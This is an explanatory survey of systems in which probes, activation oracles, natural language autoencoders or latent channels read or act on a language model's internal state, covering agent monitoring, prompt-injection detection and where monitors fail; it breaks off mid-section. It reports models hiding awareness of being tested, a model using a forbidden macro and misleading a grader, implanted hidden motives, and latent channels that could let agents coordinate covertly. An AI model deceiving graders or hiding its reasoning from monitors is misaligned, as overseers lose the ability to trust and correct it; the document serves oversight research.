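# AI systems in which one model acts on another model's live internal state: oversight benefits and security risks

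## What does it mean to act on another model's internal state?

AI models that work together usually exchange written messages or plans, which people can read too. In some newer systems, a model or a small program instead reads from another model's *internal state*, meaning everything that model computes between its input and its output, while the model is still working. The system then acts on what was read, for example by stopping an agent's next action, giving a robot a different subtask, or having a second model continue its own computation from the first one's numbers. Safety researchers read internal states hoping for warnings that do not depend on what the model writes. Engineers pass them between models mainly to save time, and to keep detail that a short written message would lose.

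In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two analysts at Barclays, propose a way to monitor an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a market-data download or a trading system. Some calls only look up information, but others place a trade or send a client instruction, which may be impossible to undo. Just before each call, a program would copy numbers from several layers of the agent's model. Two small classifiers would use these numbers to estimate whether the step needs a tool at all and whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk. Depending on the estimates, the program would let the call through, hold it for review, confine it to a sandbox or block it. Tatsat and Shater ran their classifiers on recorded agent runs, so they have not yet tested pausing an agent before a call.

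The *executor* is the model that carries out the task. The *supervisor* is the model or program that reads the executor's internal state and decides whether to intervene.

### How text becomes activations, and when a program can read them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into every token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its *activation*, or hidden state. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that Khan and Khan (2026) monitored in *The cognitive companion*, has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector, so each token produces about 107,500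 numbers. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Attention needs a memory of the earlier tokens. For each token, every layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process token $t$, the layer compares that token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_j$ of each token so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values $v_j$:

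$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Old keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the *KV cache*. It does not replace the activations. LMCache's *Hidden states*, a documentation page for cache-storage software, describes a pipeline in which a "talker" model consumes the hidden states of a "thinker" model; the software has to save those hidden states separately, because the talker cannot reconstruct them from the cache.

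*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of models that communicate without text, explains that what a program can read from a model depends on the phase. During *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces activations for every input token. During *decode*, it writes one token at a time, and each step produces activations only for the newest token and slightly lengthens the KV cache. The cache persists between steps, and *Inside vLLM's New KV Offloading Connector* (Ozeri and Harnik) describes moving it to ordinary CPU memory. Serving software soon reuses the GPU memory that held the activations, so a program must copy them as the layers produce them.

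An agent goes through both phases many times. Each tool result enters the model through a new prefill, the model decodes its reasoning and its next tool call, and ordinary software then executes the call. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a classifier that runs at the earliest of these points, after the prefill and before the model has written anything. It reads the activation of the last prompt token and estimates the probability that the next action will follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in the tool result. The last useful moment to act is after the model has finished writing the call and before the software runs it.

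### The loop: read, translate, decide, act

Google DeepMind's work on misuse detection shows all four steps in a system close to production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

The first step is to read the activation $x_j$ of each prompt token $j$ at one layer near the middle of the model.

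Those vectors mean nothing to a decision rule, so the second step translates them. The usual translator is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. In its simplest form, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight vector $w$, averages over the $n$ tokens, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

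$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right)$$

Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that best separate labelled examples. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model monitor. Other translators include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

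The third step compares the score with a threshold. A rule can also have two thresholds, so that the system accepts the probe's classification when the score is extreme and sends cases in between to a larger model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

The last step is to act on the probe's score. For Gemini, a high score triggers a mitigation in place of normal generation, and the findings informed probes that Google has deployed to users. For an agent, the natural action is to hold the tool call. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts and suspends a proposed call, works out how it would change the environment, and then either lets it run or blocks it and sends the agent feedback.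 That monitor judges the call and its effects rather than activations, but a probe score could also determine whether the call runs.

The loop is *live* only if the reading arrives in time to change the action it concerns. To ensure this, a supervisor can either work fast enough or make the executor wait. Much of the available tooling does neither. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models, added a feature in version 0.18.0 that saves hidden states to disk. When Schmitt-Ulms described it in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the feature saved only the prompt's hidden states, so a supervisor relying on it would learn nothing about the reasoning that followed. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* page recommends the feature for training other models and for offline analysis, and those uses seem appropriate.

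Part of the difficulty is the volume of data. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of hidden states for an 8,000-token text take up 268 MB on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a library that copies this data out in the background and slows moderate online serving by about 6% on average. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a post from the same project, DMI-Lib captures data both while the model processes the prompt (prefill) and while it generates text (decode). But when the model produces data faster than the hardware link can carry it, the operator has to either stall the model or leave some requests unobserved. If the operator chooses the second option, a supervisor would miss requests when the system is busiest.

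The alternative is to compute the score next to the model and send out only the score. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers at once inside vLLM and kept 97–98% of normal throughput. It measured speed and classification accuracy but did not test interventions on a working agent. Still, these results make it unlikely that computing time would prevent a simple probe from acting before a tool call.

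### How good is the score?

Suppose a supervisor scores ten tool calls. The four risky calls get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six safe ones get 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The most common summary of such a detector is its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which some papers call AUC. It is the probability that a random risky case scores above a random safe one, counting ties as half. Four risky and six safe calls make 24 pairs. The risky call at 0.9 scores above all six safe calls, the one at 0.7 scores above five, the one at 0.6 scores above four and ties with one, and the one at 0.3 scores above two and ties with one. The total is 6 + 5 + 4.5 + 2.5 = 18 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

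AUROC measures how well the detector ranks cases but doesn't determine the alarm threshold, so a supervisor has to pick one. The *false-alarm rate* then matters. It is the share of safe cases in which the detector raises an alarm.

| Pause every call scoring at least | Risky calls paused | Safe calls paused | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 33% |
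| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 67% |

All three rows describe the same detector with the same AUROC. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimizing a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. They also point out that attackers' prompts closely resemble requests for defensive security work, so it is hard to catch attacks without raising false alarms.

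### Who may read and who may write

The Gemini probes use the simplest arrangement, in which the supervisor only reads the executor's internal state. It can stop the executor or call a person, but it doesn't change the executor's computation. Ko and colleagues call this "passive programming". A bad supervisor of this kind can affect the executor only by interrupting good work or letting bad work continue.

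In a second arrangement, the supervisor reads the executor's internal state and then directs what the executor does. Khan and Khan's system is a small example. Their probe reads layer 28 of Gemma 4 E4B, averages over the last ten generated tokens and checks for signs that the agent has begun to loop, drift or get stuck. If it finds them, the system inserts written guidance into the agent's context. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.840, but on only 35 examples with approximate labels, and Khan and Khan present the work as a feasibility study. A *planner* goes further and sets the executor's next subtask. The supervisor can also change the executor's activations directly, typically by adding a vector associated with some behaviour, a technique called activation steering. Unlike written guidance, which appears in the agent's context, an added vector leaves no message for someone checking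 the system afterwards to find.

In the third arrangement, two models each write into the other's computation as they run. In the Bicameral Model of Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), for example, two language models exchange hidden states at every generated token. A connection that carries internal state between models without turning it into text is a *latent channel*. Latent channels can also be one-way, like the one from thinker to talker. *Coupling* is the general word for arrangements in which one model's computation depends on another's internal state while both run. Any route into a model's computation can carry mistakes, or state that somebody has tampered with, and two-way coupling has two such routes.

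### The alternative: reading only the transcript

In most agent monitoring, the supervisor reads the *transcript* rather than the model's internal state. The transcript is the visible record of messages, tool calls and actions, sometimes including the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. One monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) applies fixed rules, such as stopping at the second tool error, and takes a median of only 7 microseconds per run. But a transcript can look fine when the action is wrong. In the same paper, researchers corrupted tool calls in ways that left them well formed. The calls still executed, and the error rule fired on 3.2% of 374 runs, compared with 3.5% for the same tasks without corruption.

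That monitor is weak, and a language model reading the same record can do far better. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studies agents that meet prompt injections. Guard models that read the finished tool call reached AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00, but they gave no advance warning because the call already existed. A monitor that reads the written reasoning can warn sooner. A probe on hidden states could in principle do the same, but in this study the hidden states gave no earlier signal than the reasoning did. Access to internal state therefore doesn't guarantee an earlier warning. Text also has the advantage that a person can check it without special tools.

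### Who has the access

Reading activations requires running code inside the model's forward pass, or at least in the system that serves the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma can do this, but it takes work. Ko and colleagues wrote their plug-in because serving engines drop features that developers rely on during research, in exchange for lower running costs. Even with access to the serving system, nobody can copy the attention weights $a_{tj}$ without changing the fast attention code in modern engines, because that code never stores them as a separate table. Two-way coupling requires the most access because it uses the internals of both models.

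A customer of a closed API sends text and gets text back. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes this as black-box access, which excludes weights, activations and gradients. Often the customer does not get the full transcript either. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation, the model's reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, and according to another OpenAI guide, users see only summaries of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators' access often stops at the API and depends on the developer's discretion.

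The obstacle is mostly policy. A provider could return a probe score with each response, and Ko and colleagues' plug-in can already return captured states with the generated text. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what a company that builds an agent on a closed model typically has: logs, prompts, tool-call traces and the configuration of the agent software, but not the model's internals. Unless the provider returns a probe score or captured states, a company that also runs the tools can hold a call before it executes but can't base that decision on the model's activations. The provider has the activations but may not control the tools.

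## How does one model read another's activations?

When a supervisor copies an executor's activations, it gets thousands of numbers per token, almost none of which mean anything on their own. Researchers have built readers to interpret them, ranging from a single weighted sum to a second language model that describes the activation in several sentences. More expressive readers tend to need more compute, and it is harder to tell whether their output reflects the activation or patterns the reader learned in training.

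### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one property, which its builders choose before training. For a single activation $h$, the score is $s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.

The training data define the question. Researchers run the model on examples that they have labelled yes ($y=1$) or no ($y=0$), save the activations, and usually fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression, which minimizes

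$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i) \,\right]$$

A simpler method takes the average activation of each group and uses the difference between the averages as $w$. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) uses this method for four of its ten probes, which are meant to detect whether a model has recognized that it is being tested. Training prompts for such probes come in contrasting pairs. One prompt in a pair might tell the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

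Suppose activations had only two numbers. Three evaluation prompts give (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), with average (4, 1). Three real-user prompts give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (0, 1), with average (1, 2). The difference is $w = (3, -1)$, and $b = -6$ puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new activation (3, 2) then gets $3 \cdot 3 - 2 - 6 = 1$, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the probe classes it as an evaluation. An activation of (2, 1) gets $-1$, and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, so the probe classes it as a real-user prompt. The 0.73 is not yet a probability, because the difference of averages does not fit the scale of $w$ and $b$ to the training labels, as logistic regression does. Doubling both would leave every classification unchanged but raise that score to 0.88.

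The probe will use any difference between the two groups, including one its builders never noticed. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations, even when the conversation was about something else. But the same copies supplied both training and test examples, so the probes may have learned to recognize the copy rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the probes would recognize the word in a copy that wasn't used to train them.

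Linear probes also cannot express some simple rules, such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". According to Kramár and colleagues, probes were first used to find out what information a layer contains, and newer monitoring probes add attention over the tokens or a moving average to the basic weighted sum.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe's thousands of weights are about as hard to read as the activation. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to fix this by splitting the activation into parts that people can name. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

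$$h \approx c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. In Gemma-2-9B, an activation has 3,584 numbers, and the dictionary used below has 16,384 features. Each feature is labeled, usually by a language model, based on the texts that activate it most.

Spanioli and David build GateWatch's classifiers from these features. The system reduces each feature to yes-or-no facts about whether it was active on the last token, on any token, or on at least two. It keeps the facts whose frequency differs most between positive and negative examples, then looks for a short rule that joins them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. In one of their examples, a spam filter uses two features, one for offers and one for personal forms of address. It flags "Get your free prize" because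 the message activates the offer feature and doesn't end in a personal address, but it passes "Thanks, John", which ends with a name.

On 24 text-classification tasks, readable rules with at most five logic gates averaged 80.49% accuracy and used an average of 3.8 features. A classifier with access to all 16,384 features reached 81.66%. The best probe on raw activations, which is not readable, reached 83.84%, a little over three points higher than the rules.

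That comparison favours the rules, which could use every token and all 42 layers, while the other classifiers used only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David restricted the rules to the same input, accuracy fell to 74.02%, nearly ten points behind the best probe. More flexible classifiers did no better with the features selected for the five-gate rules, so the logic doesn't explain the gap. Most of the loss probably comes from reducing an activation to a handful of yes-or-no facts.

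The rules beat the full SAE classifier by 2.57 points on tasks such as spam and sentiment, where the label depends on which concepts appear, but trailed it by 5.58 points on tasks that require relating one statement to another. This is a bad sign for agent supervision, because whether a tool call is acceptable often depends on how it relates to the user's request. The rules are also only as readable as the feature labels, which are machine-written and sometimes vague or wrong. Spanioli and David did not test whether people understand the rules better than a short list of probe weights.

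### Activation oracles

A probe or a rule needs new training for each new question. An activation oracle takes questions in ordinary language, so a supervisor can decide what to ask when reading the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by adding a small set of weights to a copy of the model they want to read, the *target*, and training those weights. In a live system, the target would be the executor.

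Reading three activations from layer 18 works as follows. The oracle's prompt names the layer, contains three question marks as placeholder tokens, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle processes this prompt through its first two layers, which gives each placeholder a vector $h_i$ of the oracle's own. Software then adds the target's activation $v_i$, rescaled to the length of $h_i$:

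$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

If the placeholder's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the target's activation is (0, 200), scaling the activation to length 5 gives (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The oracle gets the direction of the target's activation but not its length. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it, but the vectors at those positions grew too long during training.

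Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers a question about a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant has, but sees only activations from the conversation. Others are yes-or-no questions made from standard classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle receives up to 20 activations and predicts the text just before or after them, a task that needs no human labels.

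The main tests used models that conceal information, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. In the game of Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word that it never writes. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal state. For models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the oracle succeeded in 59% of cases and the earlier method in 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that uses only text. In a fourth test, it matched a specialized tool at identifying what kind of bad advice a model had been fine-tuned on, but it generally failed to detect that anything was wrong with the model.

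A good score can still come from *text inversion*, where the oracle reconstructs the text around the activation and answers from that. This gives nothing new to a supervisor that already has the transcript. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for open-weight models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as the person's favourite food, up from about 5% without oracle training. So the oracles recover some, but not much, of the information that is absent from the text.

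In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make oracles' answers more specific. Their best single change was to split a target's written reasoning in two, show the oracle activations from the first part, and train it on questions about the second. The new oracles were less vague and invented fewer details, but Bauer and colleagues still describe hallucination as frequent. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks did not beat simple linear probes, so a probe looks like the better choice for a supervisor with one fixed question.

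### Does an oracle know when it is right?

An oracle gives an answer even when the activation doesn't contain one, so its confidence matters. When Bauer and colleagues tested the original oracle on whether a model was being sycophantic, its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it answered "No" almost regardless of the activation. Yet the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. For yes-or-no questions, it is therefore better to use those scores than the oracle's written answer.

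*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five measures of confidence on the secret-word game, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. A measure is *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero is ideal. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

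| How the confidence is obtained | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers, default temperature | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scoring each of 20 candidate words directly | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle (a model that reads another model's activations) can't usefully state its confidence as a written number. One oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. Scoring candidate answers instead of having the oracle answer freely raised accuracy from between 22% and 43% to between 53% and 65%. In free text, the oracles often gave generic words such as "secret" in place of the answer.

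A supervisor watching for a short list of known risks could use this method, since it can list the possible answers in advance. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has to rely instead on agreement between samples or on the probability of the written answer. On another version of the game, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. These figures may not carry over to questions about an agent's next action, where the right answer is less clear-cut than a secret word.

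### When training creates a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva found with their secret-word models that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at recovering that model's secret. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

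The loss was specific to the word. Given a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". A linear probe could still find the missing word inside the oracle, so the information was present but didn't appear in the answer. Removing the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word to the answer.

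One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present throughout training but never helped with a training question. The experiments don't settle this. The evidence covers one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, and the effect was weaker for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Still, it gives an auditor a reason to prefer an oracle trained on the original model, or at least to test the oracle on a known secret first. Because the oracle starts as a copy of its target, the two could also share blind spots from the outset.

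### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. In *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), a model describes an activation without any question at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target at Anthropic. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer from which $h$ came, reads only that explanation and tries to produce $h$ again. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two vectors:

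$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2 \,\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and $z$ is the explanation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. Reconstruction quality is measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

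This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. Two untrained copies could in principle converge on a code that people can't read, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

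The explanations are also somewhat related to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

But explanations often contain false claims, and more training did not make them less frequent. Anyone can check claims about the input text. Among these, broad themes were more reliable than details such as names and quotations, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often true. It is unknown whether these patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to form hypotheses and then look for independent evidence.

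### Reading whether a model suspects a test

The best-known use of NLAs concerns *unverbalized evaluation awareness*, where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Safety tests are much less useful if models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a worrying comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked after the interaction, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate at which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

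Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness of being tested in any of the 50 explanations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

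Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take those 2 in 50, or 4%, as an approximate noise floor, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence. Some results are much clearer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with under 1% of real claude.ai conversations.

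No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away from it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. These results support using NLAs to compare evaluations, but the 26% figure is not an estimate of how often the model suspected a test, particularly since checking more tokens would tend to raise it.

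To address the lack of ground truth, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its final answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether ten linear probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, could predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. None consistently beat chance.

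That result is discouraging, although the sign is an imperfect label. Even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of responses on one set of agent tests. The readers were also built on the original model and then applied to the retrained one, so some signal may have been lost. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the Anthropic results. For now, a supervisor should not rely on any of these methods to detect a model's unspoken suspicions.

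### Live use and cost

| Reader | Work per reading | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum | Live, including on Gemini traffic |
| GateWatch rule | About four weighted sums per token, then a table lookup | Inside a serving engine, but not on a live agent |
| Activation oracle | A run of a model as large as the target | Audits and benchmarks |
| NLA | About 500 generated tokens per activation | Audits, including two before release |

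The methods also differ in how much compute their training takes. Karvonen and colleagues report that training an oracle takes 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs) for the reinforcement-learning stage of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B.

NLAs can still be worthwhile for auditing. Anthropic used them in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, Mythos used a macro that its instructions forbade and added a variable declaring that it had used none. The NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned that purpose. In a controlled test on a model with an implanted hidden motive, an auditing agent with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data.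 Agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%.

Live supervision is harder to justify given how much compute these methods use. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. An oracle that scores "yes" and "no" once before each tool call would use far less compute and might be practical for irreversible actions, but Karvonen and colleagues evaluated theirs only as an auditing tool. An NLA could likewise read a few selected activations, if the supervisor knew which ones to select. On Anthropic's blackmail test, explanations of the 50 sampled tokens showed less awareness of being tested than the model had openly written, because the samples mostly missed the short passage where it expressed that awareness. Even the explanations of tokens next to that passage didn't mention a test.

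## How do two running models exchange internal states?

Probes and oracles turn an executor's activations into a score or a sentence, while latent channels pass internal states to another model without that conversion. Engineers built latent channels to get better or faster answers, not for supervision, and most of the evidence about them is benchmark scores. They matter for oversight mainly because they replace messages that a person could have read.

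### Merging one activation into another

The simplest method comes from Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. Models A and B each receive a prompt. A runs only up to a chosen layer, and software copies $a$, the activation of its last prompt token. B also runs up to a chosen layer, where its last prompt token has activation $b$. Software replaces $b$ with a combination of the two, and B then runs its remaining layers and writes its answer as usual. Ramesh and Li tried three combinations:

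$$f(a,b) = a + b, \qquad f(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b), \qquad f(a,b) = a$$

If A's activation is $a = (4, 0)$ and B's is $b = (0, 2)$, the sum is (4, 2), the mean is (2, 1) and replacement gives (4, 0). This combination happens once, at one token and one layer. Replacement discards B's activation for that token, but B keeps its activations for the earlier tokens, which probably hold most of the information it needs.

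In one test, A's prompt says that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and B's prompt asks which country Alice is in. With two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, B answered 2% of such questions correctly without communication, 77% when A wrote it a message, and 83% with replacement. A single model given both prompts reached 86%. The sum and the mean did worse than a written message, at 71% and 70%. Ramesh and Li suspect that these combinations produce vectors unlike the ones B's later layers normally receive; a sum, for example, is about twice the usual length. The test had only 100 questions, and they used the same task to choose the layers, so replacement's six-point lead over text is weak evidence that it works better.

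Ramesh and Li also gave both models the same question and compared merging with a two-round written debate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, debate scored 75%, merging 64% and the larger model alone 60%. Merging beat debate on 48 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and Ramesh and Li estimate that it needs less than a quarter of the compute of written communication. But some of the baselines look suspiciously low. The smaller model scored 0% on professional law, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Part of the gain may therefore come from B answering in a form that the scoring program accepts.

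### What to send, how to align it and how to merge it

Liu's survey sorts 18 methods by what the sender provides, how the method matches up the two models, and how the receiver merges the message.

The sender can provide embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), activations from later layers, or its KV cache. A cache is much larger than a single activation, but it lets the receiver look back at each of the sender's tokens separately. Liu estimates that one written token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while one activation can hold more than 40,000. The receiver may not be able to use most of that capacity, although people often cite the difference as the reason to drop text.

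Alignment matters because the same numbers can mean different things in different models. Suppose model A represents "Greece" with a large first number and model B with a large second number. If software passes (5, 0) from A to B unchanged, B's later layers will treat it as something other than "Greece". A matrix that swaps the two positions would turn it into (0, 5). Ramesh and Li learned a translation matrix by running 3,072 ordinary sentences through both models and minimizing the squared distance between B's activation and the translated version of A's. Translation raised accuracy on four of seven benchmarks and lowered it on the other three.

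*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) introduces Interlat, one of several ways to merge a message into the receiving model. Software collects the sender's last-layer activations for the whole message, and a small trained adapter rescales them. The receiver then gets them between two marker tokens, where word embeddings would normally go.

LatentMAS passes on a KV cache instead. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, describe how it works. The agents are copies of one model and work in sequence. When one agent finishes, software places its keys and values in front of the next agent's own, layer by layer. The receiver's attention then adds up values from both sets of tokens:

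$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sender}} a_{ti}\, v_i \;+ \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

The receiver's attention weights still add up to one, so any attention to the sender's tokens leaves less for the receiver's own prompt. A planner can pass its cache to specialist agents in the same way.

Cache-to-Cache (C2C) connects two different models through a trained projector that translates the sender's cache into the receiver's format. Learned gates control how much of the translated cache enters at each layer.

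| Design | What the sender provides | How the two models are aligned | How the receiver merges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation merging | One activation | Similar models, or a learned matrix | Sum, mean or replacement, once |
| Interlat | Activations for a whole message | Trained adapter | Among its input embeddings |
| LatentMAS | KV cache from all layers | Copies of the same model | In front of its own cache |
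| Cache-to-Cache | KV cache | Trained projector | Through gates, once |
| Bicameral Model | An activation at every step, in both directions | Trained translation network | Through a gate, at every step |

Latent messages can still be slow to produce. Before a LatentMAS agent hands over its cache, it generates a series of "latent thoughts" by feeding internal states back into itself one step at a time instead of choosing words. *Thought Blocks* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained module that builds the outgoing cache in one pass. On average, the system responded 8.6 times as fast as text communication and 2.5 times as fast as step-by-step latent communication, and its accuracy was 0.15 points below that of text. To show why speed matters, the paper cites an OpenAI project on the Navier–Stokes problem in which agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages. Replacing text at that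 scale would save a lot of computation, but it would also remove the messages that an investigator would want to read afterwards and could let the agents coordinate covertly.

Liu recommends latent communication for closely linked agents that exchange intermediate results quickly, and text wherever people need to inspect what passes between them.

### How the Bicameral Model works

LatentMAS agents pass a message on and stop, whereas the two models in the Bicameral Model stay connected for the whole answer. The *primary* model receives the user's question and writes the answer. The *auxiliary* model can use a tool, such as a calculator, but never receives the text of the question. Flamant and colleagues leave both models' weights unchanged and train only the interface between them, which has about 1% as many parameters as the two models combined. At every step:

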